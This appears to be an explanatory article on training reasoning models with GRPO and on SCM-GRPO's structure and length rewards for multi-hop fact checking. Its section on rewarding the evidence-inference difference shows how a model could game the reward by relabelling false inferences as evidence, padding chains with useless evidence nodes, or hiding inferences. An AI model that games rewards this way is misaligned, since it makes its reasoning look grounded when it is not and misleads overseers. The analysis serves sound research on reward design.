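# Rewarding Short, Evidence-Based Reasoning to Reduce Hallucination in Language Models

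## How reasoning models are trained, and what counts as hallucination in a chain

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working before it gives an answer. The best-known early examples are OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring text more likely. This has worked very well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. But the score usually depends on the answer alone, and reasoning models sometimes write unsupported steps. One proposed remedy is to change the score to favour short, evidence-based working.

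### Chains, steps and evidence

The reasoning chain, or chain for short, is the text a model produces between the question and the final answer. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) write this as T, A = M(x, C), where a model M receives a prompt x and some context C, and produces the chain T followed by an answer A.

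Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a step in a chain. Some count each sentence as a step, while others count labelled nodes or blocks of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The same chain may have five steps under one method and forty under another, so "per step" error rates from different papers can rarely be compared directly.

Evidence is text that the model receives, or text we can check the chain against, such as encyclopedia passages. A step is grounded if the evidence supports it, by whatever test the method uses.

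Wang and colleagues define hallucination as plausible output that conflicts with the input, the context or the facts. This definition covers two faults that can occur separately. A factual hallucination is a false statement about the world. A faithfulness hallucination is a statement that the supplied source contradicts or does not support, whether or not it is true.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the model receives this passage: "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903." The question is whether the tower was already standing when Curie received her first Nobel Prize. The model writes:

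1. The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889.
2. Curie received her first Nobel Prize in 1911.
3. 1889 is earlier than 1911, so the tower was standing.

The model's answer, yes, is correct, but step 2 is both false and ungrounded, since Curie won her second prize in 1911 and the passage dates her first to 1903. If the model had added that Curie was born in Warsaw, that step would be true but ungrounded, which is only a faithfulness hallucination. If the passage had misprinted 1903 as 1908, a step that copied 1908 would be grounded but false.

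"Faithfulness" has another meaning in this literature, which causes some confusion. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, call a chain unfaithful when it diverges from the computation inside the model. A chain can agree with its source passage at every step and still be a poor record of how the model reached its answer.

### Outcome rewards

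An outcome reward is a training score that depends only on whether the final answer is right. Often a simple program computes it by comparing the model's answer with a stored one and returning 1 or 0. Wang and colleagues call this a verifiable reward and describe it as the prevailing approach since DeepSeek-R1. Before that, developers commonly trained a separate model to assign the score.

The Curie chain receives an outcome reward of 1, the same as it would have with the correct date. The reward is a single number for the whole text, so it does not indicate which steps contributed to it. Training therefore raises the probability of everything the model wrote before "yes", including the false date.

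Outcome rewards do discourage some false steps. If a false step usually leads to a wrong answer, the model usually loses its reward for taking it, so training over many questions makes such steps rarer. The errors that remain are those that don't make the answer wrong on the training questions. Yes-or-no questions allow many of these errors because one of the only two possible answers is right. If the question had asked for the number of years between the two events, the 1911 error would have made the answer wrong.

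An alternative is a process reward, which scores each step separately. Wang and colleagues cite work in which stepwise scoring was more reliable than a single score for the whole text. But something has to judge every step, and a date in a history question has no equivalent of the program that checks a sum.

### Group relative policy optimization

Most of the methods that try to fix this build on group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question the model writes a group of answers, each with its own chain. Every answer i gets a reward rᵢ, and GRPO converts the reward into an advantage:

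Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Other terms in the algorithm limit how much the model can change in one update.

In an example with four answers to the Curie question, chain 1 has the right date and answers yes. Chain 2 has the false date, 1911, and also answers yes. Chains 3 and 4 answer no. The outcome rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Chains 3 and 4 each get an advantage of −1. Chains 1 and 2 each get (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, so the update reinforces the false date as strongly as the true one.

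Now suppose the model has improved and all four chains answer yes. Every reward is 1, which is also the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

Extra reward terms have a larger effect here than their size suggests. Suppose a developer adds a small bonus for some property of the chain, and the four chains earn 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 and 0. The table gives the total rewards and advantages for a group with two right answers and a group with four.

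| | Reward, two right | Advantage | Reward, four right | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 1 | 1.04 | +1.02 | 1.04 | +1.41 |
| Chain 2 | 1.02 | +0.98 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Chain 3 | 0.02 | −0.98 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Chain 4 | 0.00 | −1.02 | 1.00 | −1.41 |

The bonus hardly affects the update in the group with two right answers, but it determines the whole update in the group with four. There, a gap of 0.04 between the best and worst chain produces larger advantages than the gap between right and wrong answers did in the group with two.

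The reward of a correct answer is 1 + w·bᵢ, where bᵢ is the bonus and w is its weight. If every answer in a group is correct, the mean reward is 1 + w·mean(b) and the standard deviation is w·std(b). The advantage is therefore Aᵢ = (bᵢ − mean(b)) / std(b), which does not depend on w. Cutting the weight tenfold leaves the advantages in these groups unchanged. The same holds when every answer is wrong. Some later variants of GRPO do not divide by the standard deviation, and in those the advantages in the group with four correct answers would be only +0.02, 0, 0 and −0.02.

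When a method adds terms to the reward, those terms account for more and more of what the model learns as it gets better at its training questions, because more of its groups contain only correct answers. It also matters a great deal what the terms measure. If the bonus depends only on shortness, and the chain with the false date is the shortest of four that reach the correct answer, GRPO will favour the false date over the true one.

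### Why reasoning models came under suspicion

Much of the public concern about hallucination in reasoning models goes back to one table in the system card, a safety report, that OpenAI (2025) published for o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people built from publicly available facts, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, the rates were 51% for o3, 79% for o4-mini and 44% for o1.

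OpenAI expected the poor result for o4-mini, since smaller models have less world knowledge. It had only a partial explanation for o3, which was that the model makes more claims overall, and so more accurate and more false ones. The PersonQA accuracy figures, 59% for o3 and 47% for o1, support this. If accuracy and hallucination rate are both shares of all questions, as the figures suggest, then o1 gave neither a right answer nor a hallucinated one on 37% of questions, and o3 on only 8%. Much of the doubling in hallucination rate, from 16% for o1 to 33% for o3, would then come from o3 answering questions that o1 did not.

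The table is weaker evidence against reasoning training than the coverage implied. All three models, including o1, are reasoning models that OpenAI trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of that training. PersonQA is also an internal OpenAI test, and the developer and blogger Simon Willison could find no further details about it. He doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines (Willison, 2025).

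A better test compares a reasoning model with a version of the same model that does not reason. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made twelve such comparisons in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, using SimpleQA and TriviaQA, a larger and easier set of trivia questions. They withheld the Wikipedia excerpts that come with TriviaQA, so the models had to answer from memory. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the answers. They sorted the reasoning models by how they were trained.

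Four models had gone through the full pipeline of fine-tuning on example chains followed by reinforcement learning. All four were more accurate than their non-reasoning counterparts on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3, and 79.0% against 76.8% on TriviaQA. The other three models gained a percentage point or less on SimpleQA.

Three models skipped the fine-tuning and were trained only with reinforcement learning. Their accuracy mostly fell, in some cases dramatically. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero dropped from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. The only gain was DeepMath-Zero's 0.6 points on SimpleQA, and that model lost 20.1 points on TriviaQA. The remaining five models learned only by imitating chains, mostly those of a stronger model. Each model's average accuracy over the two tests fell, by between 0.4 and 9.6 points.

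Yao and colleagues read these results as showing that the full pipeline reduces hallucination and that the partial ones increase it. The pattern is consistent, but they measured accuracy, under which "I don't know" and a confident falsehood score the same. A model could therefore gain accuracy and hallucinate more, as o3 apparently did on PersonQA. The baselines also differed. They compared the reinforcement-only models with the base models from which training began. Of the full-pipeline models, they compared DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller GLM model with chat models, because the natural baseline was unavailable or too expensive to run, and Qwen3-32B with itself in non-reasoning mode. That last comparison measures the effect of writing a chain rather than the effect of having trained on chains.

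They also inspected the chains, which is perhaps more useful here than the scores, and found two recurrent faults. In "flaw repetition", a model tries seemingly different approaches that all rest on the same mistaken idea. In "think-answer mismatch", the final answer does not follow from the chain. Both were more common in models from the partial pipelines. So some of the lost accuracy reflects loops and broken outputs, and need not mean that the model had stored false facts.

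Later surveys have not resolved the question. Wang and colleagues list the Yao paper among those that consistently find more hallucination in reasoning models, but that description fits only the paper's results for partial training pipelines. Hu and colleagues correctly report that the results differed by pipeline, and contrast them with a study by Li and Ng, who found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after fine-tuning.

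### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The models in those studies are now old, and current ones span a much wider range. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a widely used test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and refusals, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one.

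Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, and its more capable successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, has 11%. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, have far higher rates of 59% and 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2, has a rate of roughly 69%, calculated from its 68% correct answers and its net score of 46 (the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect). It answered 22% of questions incorrectly, out of the 32% it did not answer correctly.

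These percentages are not directly comparable with OpenAI's from 2025. If the PersonQA figures are shares of all questions, o3's 33% becomes about 80% under the Artificial Analysis definition (0.33 out of 0.41), and o1's 16% becomes about 30%. The questions also differ, so even the converted figures are only roughly comparable.

A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. On Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard for the earlier version of the test, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question it would have got wrong. The net score doesn't reward this, because refusals earn nothing. Net scores have risen quickly. In the paper that introduced the benchmark in 2025, the best model scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54. The revision of the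 test does not explain the rise, since Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models score about 2 points lower on the new version.

All of these tests grade the final answer, and most of them ask for facts from memory. A model that reasoned like the Curie chain would pass all of them. SCM-GRPO, a training method from 2026, instead rewards the chain itself, using two terms. Each labelled step in a chain is a node, and the structure reward rises with the number of evidence nodes minus the number of inferred nodes. The length reward penalises chains whose length falls outside a target interval.

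## SCM-GRPO: a reward for more evidence, fewer inferences and a set length

*Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCM-GRPO for multi-hop fact verification. In this task, a model decides whether a set of documents supports a claim. "Multi-hop" means that no single document is enough to decide.

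They drew their claims from two existing datasets, both built on Wikipedia. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) defines a claim's number of hops as its number of supporting documents, from two to four. One of its three-hop claims is that the Ford Fusion came out for the 2006 model year and that the 1997 CART season's Rookie of the Year drives it in NASCAR. One document covers the car, another reports that Patrick Carpentier races it, and the third identifies Carpentier as that Rookie of the Year. *EX-FEVER* (2023) has over 60,000 claims of two or three hops, each with a human-written explanation.

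SCM-GRPO has two possible verdicts, Supported and Refuted, but HoVer's negative label, "Not-Supported", is weaker than Refuted. Jiang and colleagues started with separate labels for claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it leaves open. In a check of 100 claims, a further annotator agreed with the majority label only 63% of the time. Merging the two labels raised agreement to 90%. A negative verdict on a HoVer claim therefore means only that the documents don't support it, and the claim may still be true.

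### The reasoning graph

SCM stands for structural causal model, and the notation comes from there. A chain in SCM-GRPO has three kinds of component:

- U, the exogenous variables, which are facts taken from the documents. These are the evidence nodes.
- V, the endogenous variables, which are intermediate conclusions and the final verdict. These are the inferred nodes.
- F, the structural functions, which record the nodes that each inferred node depends on. Those nodes are its parents.

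A step here is a labelled node. An EX-FEVER claim about the singer John Mayer shows how the pieces fit. The claim is that Mayer, an American singer-songwriter, had a debut EP that an American label belonging to Sony Music later re-released. A graph for it could look like this:

| Node | Content | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | John Mayer is an American singer-songwriter whose first EP was *Inside Wants Out* | none |
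| u₂ | Columbia Records later re-released *Inside Wants Out* | none |
| u₃ | Columbia Records is an American label belonging to Sony Music | none |
| v₁ | An American label belonging to Sony Music re-released Mayer's first EP | u₁, u₂, u₃ |
| v₂ | The claim is supported | u₁, v₁ |

This graph has three evidence nodes and two inferred nodes, or (3, 2) for short. It is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that every link points from a parent to the node that depends on it and no path leads from a node back to itself. Bu and colleagues also require that an inferred node be added only after all its parents, so v₁ can't appear before u₃.

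The rule prevents a model from citing a node that it has not yet written, but it does not check whether the parents support the new node. For example, if v₁ were changed to "Warner Music owned the label", its three parents would still be present and the graph would still be valid. The rule also does not check whether an evidence node matches the documents, because a node counts as evidence if the model labels it as evidence.

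Bu and colleagues state explicitly that, despite the name, this is not causal inference. They use the notation to organise dependencies, and disclaim interventions and counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates what that leaves out with a model of a gas grill. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter setting, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With these equations, we can intervene by setting the flame to low, regardless of the gas level, and calculate that the meat will come out rare. The graph alone shows which variables depend on which, but not how.

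SCM-GRPO keeps the graph but has no equations to solve, so we can't set u₃ to "Columbia belongs to Warner" and calculate a new verdict. We could try a kind of intervention by editing that node in the text, having the model continue from there and checking whether the verdict changes. Without a test like that, the links only show what the model wrote about its reasoning, and it may have reached the verdict some other way.

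### Training data and fine-tuning

The first stage of training teaches the model to write labelled graphs, which a language model doesn't do unprompted. Bu and colleagues used 60% of the training claims from HoVer and EX-FEVER as seed data. They gave the claims and evidence to a larger "teacher" model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with instructions to write U, V, F and a verdict.

The teacher produced 10,539 candidate chains. Bu and colleagues removed 96 because the verdict didn't match the dataset's label and 3 more because of their length, which left 10,440. They found no formatting errors.

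These numbers are a little odd. HoVer has 18,171 training claims, 60% of which is about 10,900, and EX-FEVER's training set is more than twice as large as HoVer's, so the teacher apparently produced candidates for only part of the seed data. The teacher also matched the label on 99.1% of candidates, whereas Jiang and colleagues' human annotators matched it on 90% in their two-label check on HoVer. Perhaps the 10,539 candidates had already been filtered, which would explain both the low count and the high match rate.

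Bu and colleagues say the filter limits how much of the teacher's faulty logic reaches the student. But the filter compares only the final verdict with the label, so, like an outcome reward, it misses reasoning errors when the verdict is correct. For example, it accepts a chain that states a false date but correctly concludes "Supported".

They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the filtered chains. Each target text follows a fixed template: evidence nodes, inferred nodes, functions, verdict. Fine-tuning minimises the usual loss,

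L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the input and yₜ is the token at position t of the target text. The model learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. The loss makes no distinction between copying a fact from a document and copying the word "Supported". After this stage the model reliably writes labelled nodes, and a program can count them. The reinforcement learning stage depends on that count.

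### The three reward terms

The second stage is GRPO, and the reward for each chain y has three parts.

**Correctness.** R_c(y) is an ordinary outcome reward, equal to r_correct if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Bu and colleagues wanted r_correct to be large, and their best configuration sets it to 20.

**Structure.** R_s(y) = γ · tanh((|U| − |V|) / δ)

Here |U| and |V| are the numbers of evidence and inferred nodes, γ sets the size of the reward and δ sets how quickly it levels off. The function tanh rises from −1 to +1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Bu and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor, by which they mean that a conclusion should rest on as much direct evidence and as few inferences as possible. They expect the term to discourage needless intermediate reasoning and the loops of hallucination that can occur in long chains.

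**Length.** R_l(y) = −λ · dist(L(y), [l_min, l_max])

L(y) is the chain's length in tokens. The distance is zero if that length is inside the interval, and otherwise it is the number of tokens by which the chain is too short or too long. The stated purpose is to reduce the risk of hallucination in very long chains, but the formula penalises chains that are too short equally.

The total reward is R(y) = R_c(y) + β_s · R_s(y) + β_l · R_l(y). In the best configuration, the structure weight β_s is 0.5, the length weight β_l is 0.2 and the length interval is 80 to 160 tokens. Bu and colleagues don't give values for γ, δ or λ, so readers can't work out from the paper how large the two extra terms were in practice.

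None of the three reward terms evaluates a node's content, and none enforces the parent rule. During reinforcement learning, only the habits learned in fine-tuning keep the model following that rule.

### Where the length interval comes from

The extra reward terms came from an observation about the teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Bu and colleagues had it write graph-structured chains for EX-FEVER claims and compared accuracy with the number of nodes. Accuracy rose with chain length up to a point and then fell. It was also higher when evidence nodes outnumbered inferred nodes by a wider margin.

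That analysis measures length in nodes, while the reward measures it in tokens. The two are related, but a five-node chain might take 80 tokens or 300, depending on how wordy the nodes are. A model can therefore meet the token limit by shortening the wording of each node without using fewer nodes. This doesn't help if long chains go wrong because each extra inference is another chance for error.

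Bu and colleagues estimated the interval from the lengths of the teacher's chains that reached the right verdict, not from the inverted U. They did this to avoid tuning it on the test set, which is sensible. But over 99% of the candidates reached the right verdict, so restricting the estimate to those chains changes almost nothing. The interval therefore describes how long the teacher's chains usually were and gives very little information about the length at which accuracy peaks. Bu and colleagues also tried other intervals, so they evidently didn't choose one from the distribution of lengths alone.

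The reward also doesn't adjust its target length for difficulty: two-hop and four-hop claims both have a target of 80 to 160 tokens. The teacher did better with short chains on claims with few hops, and lost accuracy when its chains were too short for claims with many. In the paper's lay summary, Bu and colleagues write that their method trains the model to avoid both reasoning too long on easy claims and reasoning too briefly on hard ones. The interval is wide enough that using it for every claim may do little harm, but a model that could settle an easy claim in 60 tokens would lose reward for doing so. It could avoid the penalty by adding a sentence or two of evidence, which the structure term also rewards.

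### What a difference rewards

In the introduction, Bu and colleagues describe their finding as a correlation between accuracy and the *ratio* of evidence to inference, but the structure term uses the difference. A chain with 3 evidence nodes and 1 inferred node gets the same structure reward as a chain with 12 and 10, because both have a difference of 2. Yet the second chain contains ten inferences, any of which could be wrong. And if a chain doubles in size at a constant ratio, say from (4, 2) to (8, 4), its reward rises.

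A model can increase the difference in several ways, and only some of them reduce hallucination. The intended way is to drop an inference that nothing supports. Another is to drop a useful one. In the Mayer graph, v₁ joins the three facts together. If the model deletes it and goes from the three facts straight to the verdict, the graph becomes (3, 1) and its reward goes up. The model presumably still has to combine the facts somehow, but the reader no longer sees it happen. (The verdict itself counts as an inferred node, so |V| can't sensibly fall below 1.)

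The model can also raise the difference by relabelling a node, which takes no extra tokens. In the Curie example from the previous section, the model wrote a false date that its passage didn't support. Suppose it presents that date as an inferred node. Changing the label to "evidence" takes one node from V and adds one to U, which raises the difference by 2. The date is still false, but the chain now appears better grounded. A program that only counts labels can't detect this reward gaming.

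Finally, the model can add evidence that it doesn't need. Suppose three chains for the Mayer claim all reach the correct verdict in 80 to 160 tokens. The concise chain is the (3, 2) graph above. The inference-heavy chain uses the same evidence but makes five inferences. The padded chain makes the same two inferences as the concise chain but has five more evidence nodes, which repeat parts of the documents or add irrelevant facts from them. Its ten nodes can average only about 16 tokens each to fit into 160, so an obvious way to pad the chain is to split one sentence into two nodes.

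With the published weights, and assuming γ = 1 and δ = 2, the rewards are as follows.

| Chain | (U, V) | Difference | tanh term | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | (3, 2) | 1 | 0.46 | 20.23 | +0.31 |
| Inference-heavy | (3, 5) | −2 | −0.76 | 19.62 | −1.35 |
| Padded | (8, 2) | 6 | 1.00 | 20.50 | +1.04 |

The inference-heavy chain gets the lowest advantage, as intended. But the padded chain gets the highest, more than three times that of the concise chain, even though its five extra nodes contribute nothing to the verdict. The rewards differ by less than 1 in 20, but every verdict is correct, so the 20 points, γ and β_s all cancel out, as the weight of the small bonus did in the previous section. Inside the length interval, the advantages depend only on the node counts and δ.

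No choice of δ can rank the concise chain above the padded one, because tanh is an increasing function and the padded chain always has the largest difference. A larger δ makes the problem worse. At δ = 10 the advantages are −0.16 for the concise chain, −1.14 for the inference-heavy chain and +1.29 for the padded one, so training would make the concise, fully grounded chain less likely.

Padding also makes the result harder to measure. If we calculate the hallucination rate as unsupported steps divided by all steps, adding five accurate but useless quotations lowers the rate without removing any errors.

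The same thing happens when every verdict is wrong, because the structure reward doesn't depend on correctness. Three wrong chains with the same node counts would have rewards of 0.23, −0.38 and 0.50 and the same advantages as before, so GRPO would reinforce a padded chain that leads to a wrong verdict. This is a minor problem in groups with both right and wrong verdicts, since with γ = 1 the structure term can change the total by at most 0.5 in either direction, compared with 20 for correctness.

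### Outside the interval

The length penalty has no such cap, and it can discourage padding. Suppose the padded chain has 200 tokens, 40 over the 160-token limit, while the other two stay within it. The penalty is then 0.2 × λ × 40 = 8λ. Its effect depends entirely on λ, so the table shows results for three values.

| Assumed λ | Reward, padded | Advantage, concise | Advantage, inference-heavy | Advantage, padded |
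|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20.42 | +0.42 | −1.38 | +0.96 |
| 0.1 | 19.70 | +1.40 | −0.85 | −0.56 |
| 1 | 12.50 | +0.79 | +0.62 | −1.41 |

At λ = 0.01 the penalty is too weak, and the padded chain still scores highest. At λ = 0.1 the reward works roughly as intended, and the concise chain scores well above the other two. At λ = 1 the penalty for the padded chain is so large that the difference between the other two hardly matters. The inference-heavy chain now has a positive advantage, nearly as high as the concise chain's, simply because it did not exceed the set length.

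A strong length penalty can outweigh correctness. At λ = 1, each token outside the interval lowers the reward by 0.2, so 100 such tokens cancel the reward for a correct verdict. A correct chain of 260 tokens would score the same as a wrong chain of 160 tokens with the same node counts. At λ = 0.1, the overrun would have to reach 1,000 tokens to have this effect, which is unlikely in a model that has learned from the teacher's short chains.

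So the length term limits padding only when the extra evidence pushes the chain past 160 tokens. It doesn't penalize padding that keeps the chain inside the interval, whatever the value of λ.

### Guarding against padding

Some of these weaknesses have known remedies. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) also trains models to write their reasoning as labelled graphs and rewards the graph's structure, but its rewards depend on how the nodes connect. One term is the share of nodes from which a path leads to the answer. Another is 1/n, where n is the number of separate pieces in the graph. If the padded chain's five extra nodes have no links, only 5 of its 10 nodes lead to the verdict and the graph has 6 separate pieces. It would score 0.5 and 0.17 on these terms, while the concise chain would score 1 on both.

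A model could get round this by listing all eight evidence nodes as parents of v₁. The program checks the links that the model declares but cannot determine whether v₁ needs them, so it catches only careless padding.

Liu and colleagues also change how the structure reward enters the advantage. They compare each chain's structure score only with those of chains that got the same result, right or wrong. A better-than-average score adds to the advantage only if the answer is correct, and a worse-than-average score subtracts from it only if the answer is wrong. Under this rule, the padded chain with a wrong verdict would get no reinforcement, but the padded chain with a correct verdict still would if its structure score remained the highest. They also don't divide by the standard deviation, so small structural differences stay small.

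Liu and colleagues checked their fine-tuning data more strictly than Bu and colleagues did. They verified the final answer and also had a language model check that each node's content fitted its label and that each node was coherent with its parents. They sent graphs that failed back for correction. The label check might catch an inference labelled as evidence, at least in the training data. However, they worked on mathematics and programming and reported accuracy, so their results don't show whether any of this reduces hallucination.

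Another approach is to count distinct sources instead of evidence nodes. In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell the two apart. They wrote fictional claims and linked each to its evidence by several paths, which led either to one study or to five. When five paths led to a single study, Qwen3-8B, the model that Bu and colleagues trained, overcounted the sources by four. But its stated confidence in the claim fell slightly, so it did not treat the repetition as extra support. The smaller Qwen3-4B did treat it as extra support. Its confidence rose from 87.5% to 95.0% when one path became five paths to the same study, almost as high as the 95.4% it gave for five separate studies.

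They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to explore such graphs, with a reward for reaching distinct sources and a penalty for revisiting them. The share of moves that revisited a source fell by 36.9 percentage points, and accuracy on the fictional claims rose by 41.5 points. But the model also learned to stop early. When six sources were available, it reached about a third of them, down from more than four fifths before training. On real scientific claims, the model also revisited sources less often, but its accuracy fell.

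This suggests that a reward for distinct sources would remove the incentive to repeat evidence, but might not get the model to use all the evidence it needs. The SCM-GRPO setting is easier in one respect, because the model is given the documents and doesn't have to search for them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, grouping duplicate evidence before the untrained model explored the graph. That came within about four points of the trained model's accuracy, with fewer repeat visits and more sources reached. The equivalent for SCM-GRPO would be to merge evidence nodes that restate the same passage before counting |U|. The padded chain would then get no credit for repetition, though it would still get credit for irrelevant facts.

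## SCM-GRPO: what the experiments measured

Bu and colleagues tested SCM-GRPO on claims from HoVer and EX-FEVER. Their main result is that the trained Qwen3-8B averaged 71.02% accuracy over five groups of claims. On the three HoVer groups, it averaged 65.8%, compared with 54.1% for the untrained model. They report no hallucination rate for either the verdicts or the chains, so any conclusion about hallucination has to be inferred from the accuracies and the counts of nodes and links.

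### The main comparison

The table shows percent accuracy on HoVer by number of hops. The average also includes EX-FEVER's two-hop and three-hop claims, but Bu and colleagues don't report the untrained Qwen3-8B's scores on those.

| Method | HoVer, 2 hops | HoVer, 3 hops | HoVer, 4 hops | Average of five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCM-GRPO (Qwen3-8B) | 73.42 | 63.15 | 60.88 | 71.02 |
| Direct prediction (GPT-3.5) | 72.56 | 61.70 | 59.57 | 69.58 |
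| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 56.29 | 57.60 | 48.28 | not reported |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, told to write a graph | 56.43 | 47.20 | 48.36 | not reported |

Another baseline, ProgramFC from *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (2023), has a language model turn each claim into a short program of questions and checks. Bu and colleagues list it among their GPT-3.5 baselines, with an average of 61.76%.

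The gain over the untrained model is large, but the untrained scores are strangely low. Qwen3-8B scored 48.28% on four-hop claims, where random guessing between the two labels would average 50%. Bu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B and Llama3.2-3B, with and without the graph, and all four scores fell between 47% and 49%. Perhaps the models gave nearly every four-hop claim the same verdict. HoVer's negative label includes claims that the documents neither support nor refute, and a model that has never seen labelled examples may divide the two labels differently. Fine-tuning on ten thousand labelled chains would fix this whether or not it made the reasoning better grounded.

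Telling an untrained model to write a graph often lowered its accuracy. Qwen3-14B fell from 57.48% to 47.22% on HoVer's two-hop claims, and Bu and colleagues take this as confirmation that unconstrained graphs introduce noise and hallucination. The pattern fits that explanation poorly. If complexity were the problem, the loss would be expected to grow with the number of hops. But on HoVer, Qwen3-14B lost at most 1.4 points on three-hop and four-hop claims, and Qwen3-8B lost ten points on three-hop claims and nothing on two-hop or four-hop claims. An untrained model may also just be bad at an unfamiliar format.

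The only close competitor, 1.44 points behind, is direct prediction, in which a model reads the documents and gives a verdict without writing a reasoning chain. This baseline is labeled GPT-3.5, probably by mistake. *GraphCheck* (Jeon and Lee, 2025) reports exactly the same three HoVer scores for direct prediction with FLAN-T5-XL, an open 3-billion-parameter model from 2022. Those scores are macro-F1, which averages a separate score for each label, but GraphCheck's plain accuracies differ from them by at most 0.3 points. SCM-GRPO's small lead is therefore probably over an older model less than half its size.

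Jeon and Lee's own method, DP-GraphCheck, scored higher than SCM-GRPO on all three HoVer groups, with 76.29, 68.70 and 66.64. It uses the much larger GPT-4o to split each claim into simple facts, and FLAN-T5-XL to check them. Bu and colleagues call their results state of the art, but their comparison omits DP-GraphCheck.

The comparison also depends on which documents each model reads. FLAN-T5-XL read only the documents that a keyword search returned, and these often lacked part of the evidence. When Jeon and Lee added the documents that annotators had marked as relevant, its scores rose by 3 to 6 points on HoVer and by 18 to 20 on EX-FEVER. Those gains are much larger than SCM-GRPO's lead, so the comparison means little unless both models read the same documents.

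The methods don't seem to share a test set. Four of the baselines (FOLK, RAG, QACheck and Search-o1) have twenty scores in total, all multiples of 0.2, as accuracies on 500 claims would be. SCM-GRPO's score of 73.42 can't be an accuracy on 500 claims, or on HoVer's full set of 1,126 two-hop validation claims, where 826 right answers give 73.36% and 827 give 73.45%.

### What reinforcement learning added to fine-tuning

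Comparing SCM-GRPO with the untrained model tests the whole pipeline. To isolate the reward's effect, we need to compare SCM-GRPO with the same model after fine-tuning alone. Bu and colleagues report two such comparisons. Adding GRPO raises the score from 73.33% to 75.42% in one table and from 69.16% to 70.35% in an appendix, gains of 2.1 and 1.2 points. The whole pipeline gains 11.8 points over the untrained model on HoVer. The three comparisons probably use different claims, so we can't subtract one gain from another, but fine-tuning evidently accounts for most of the improvement.

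The first table also includes CPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Applying CPO after fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 71.91%. Bu and colleagues suggest that pairwise comparison doesn't work well for subtle logical errors in long chains. They may be right, but their explanation doesn't identify which part of the GRPO reward helped.

Even the gain of one or two points comes from the whole reward, including its 20 points for a correct verdict. Ordinary GRPO with only an outcome reward might have achieved the same gain. Bu and colleagues didn't test this, because they removed the structure term and the length term in separate runs but never removed both together.

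### Seventeen runs on about 171 claims

An ablation removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. Bu and colleagues put their ablations in a table with other changes to the reward, each of which alters one setting of the best configuration. The full table has 17 different configurations. This is a selection:

| Change to the best configuration | Accuracy | Right answers if the test had 171 claims |
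|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7544 | 129 |
| No structure term | 0.7427 | 127 |
| Structure weight doubled to 1.0 | 0.6959 | 119 |
| No length term | 0.6433 | 110 |
| Length weight halved to 0.1 | 0.6901 | 118 |
| Length weight raised to 0.5 | 0.6901 | 118 |
| Interval of 120–240 tokens | 0.6901 | 118 |
| Interval of 160–320 tokens | 0.6959 | 119 |
| No reward for a correct verdict | 0.7018 | 120 |
| Reward for a correct verdict raised to 80 | 0.7018 | 120 |

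The last column is inferred from rounding; Bu and colleagues do not report it. The 17 configurations produced only seven different accuracies, and each equals a whole number divided by 171, to four decimal places. This is the smallest test size that fits. A test of 342 claims would also fit, but only if all seven counts of correct answers happened to be even. HoVer has 4,000 validation claims, and *ReflectFact* (2026), a more recent method for the same task, used all of them.

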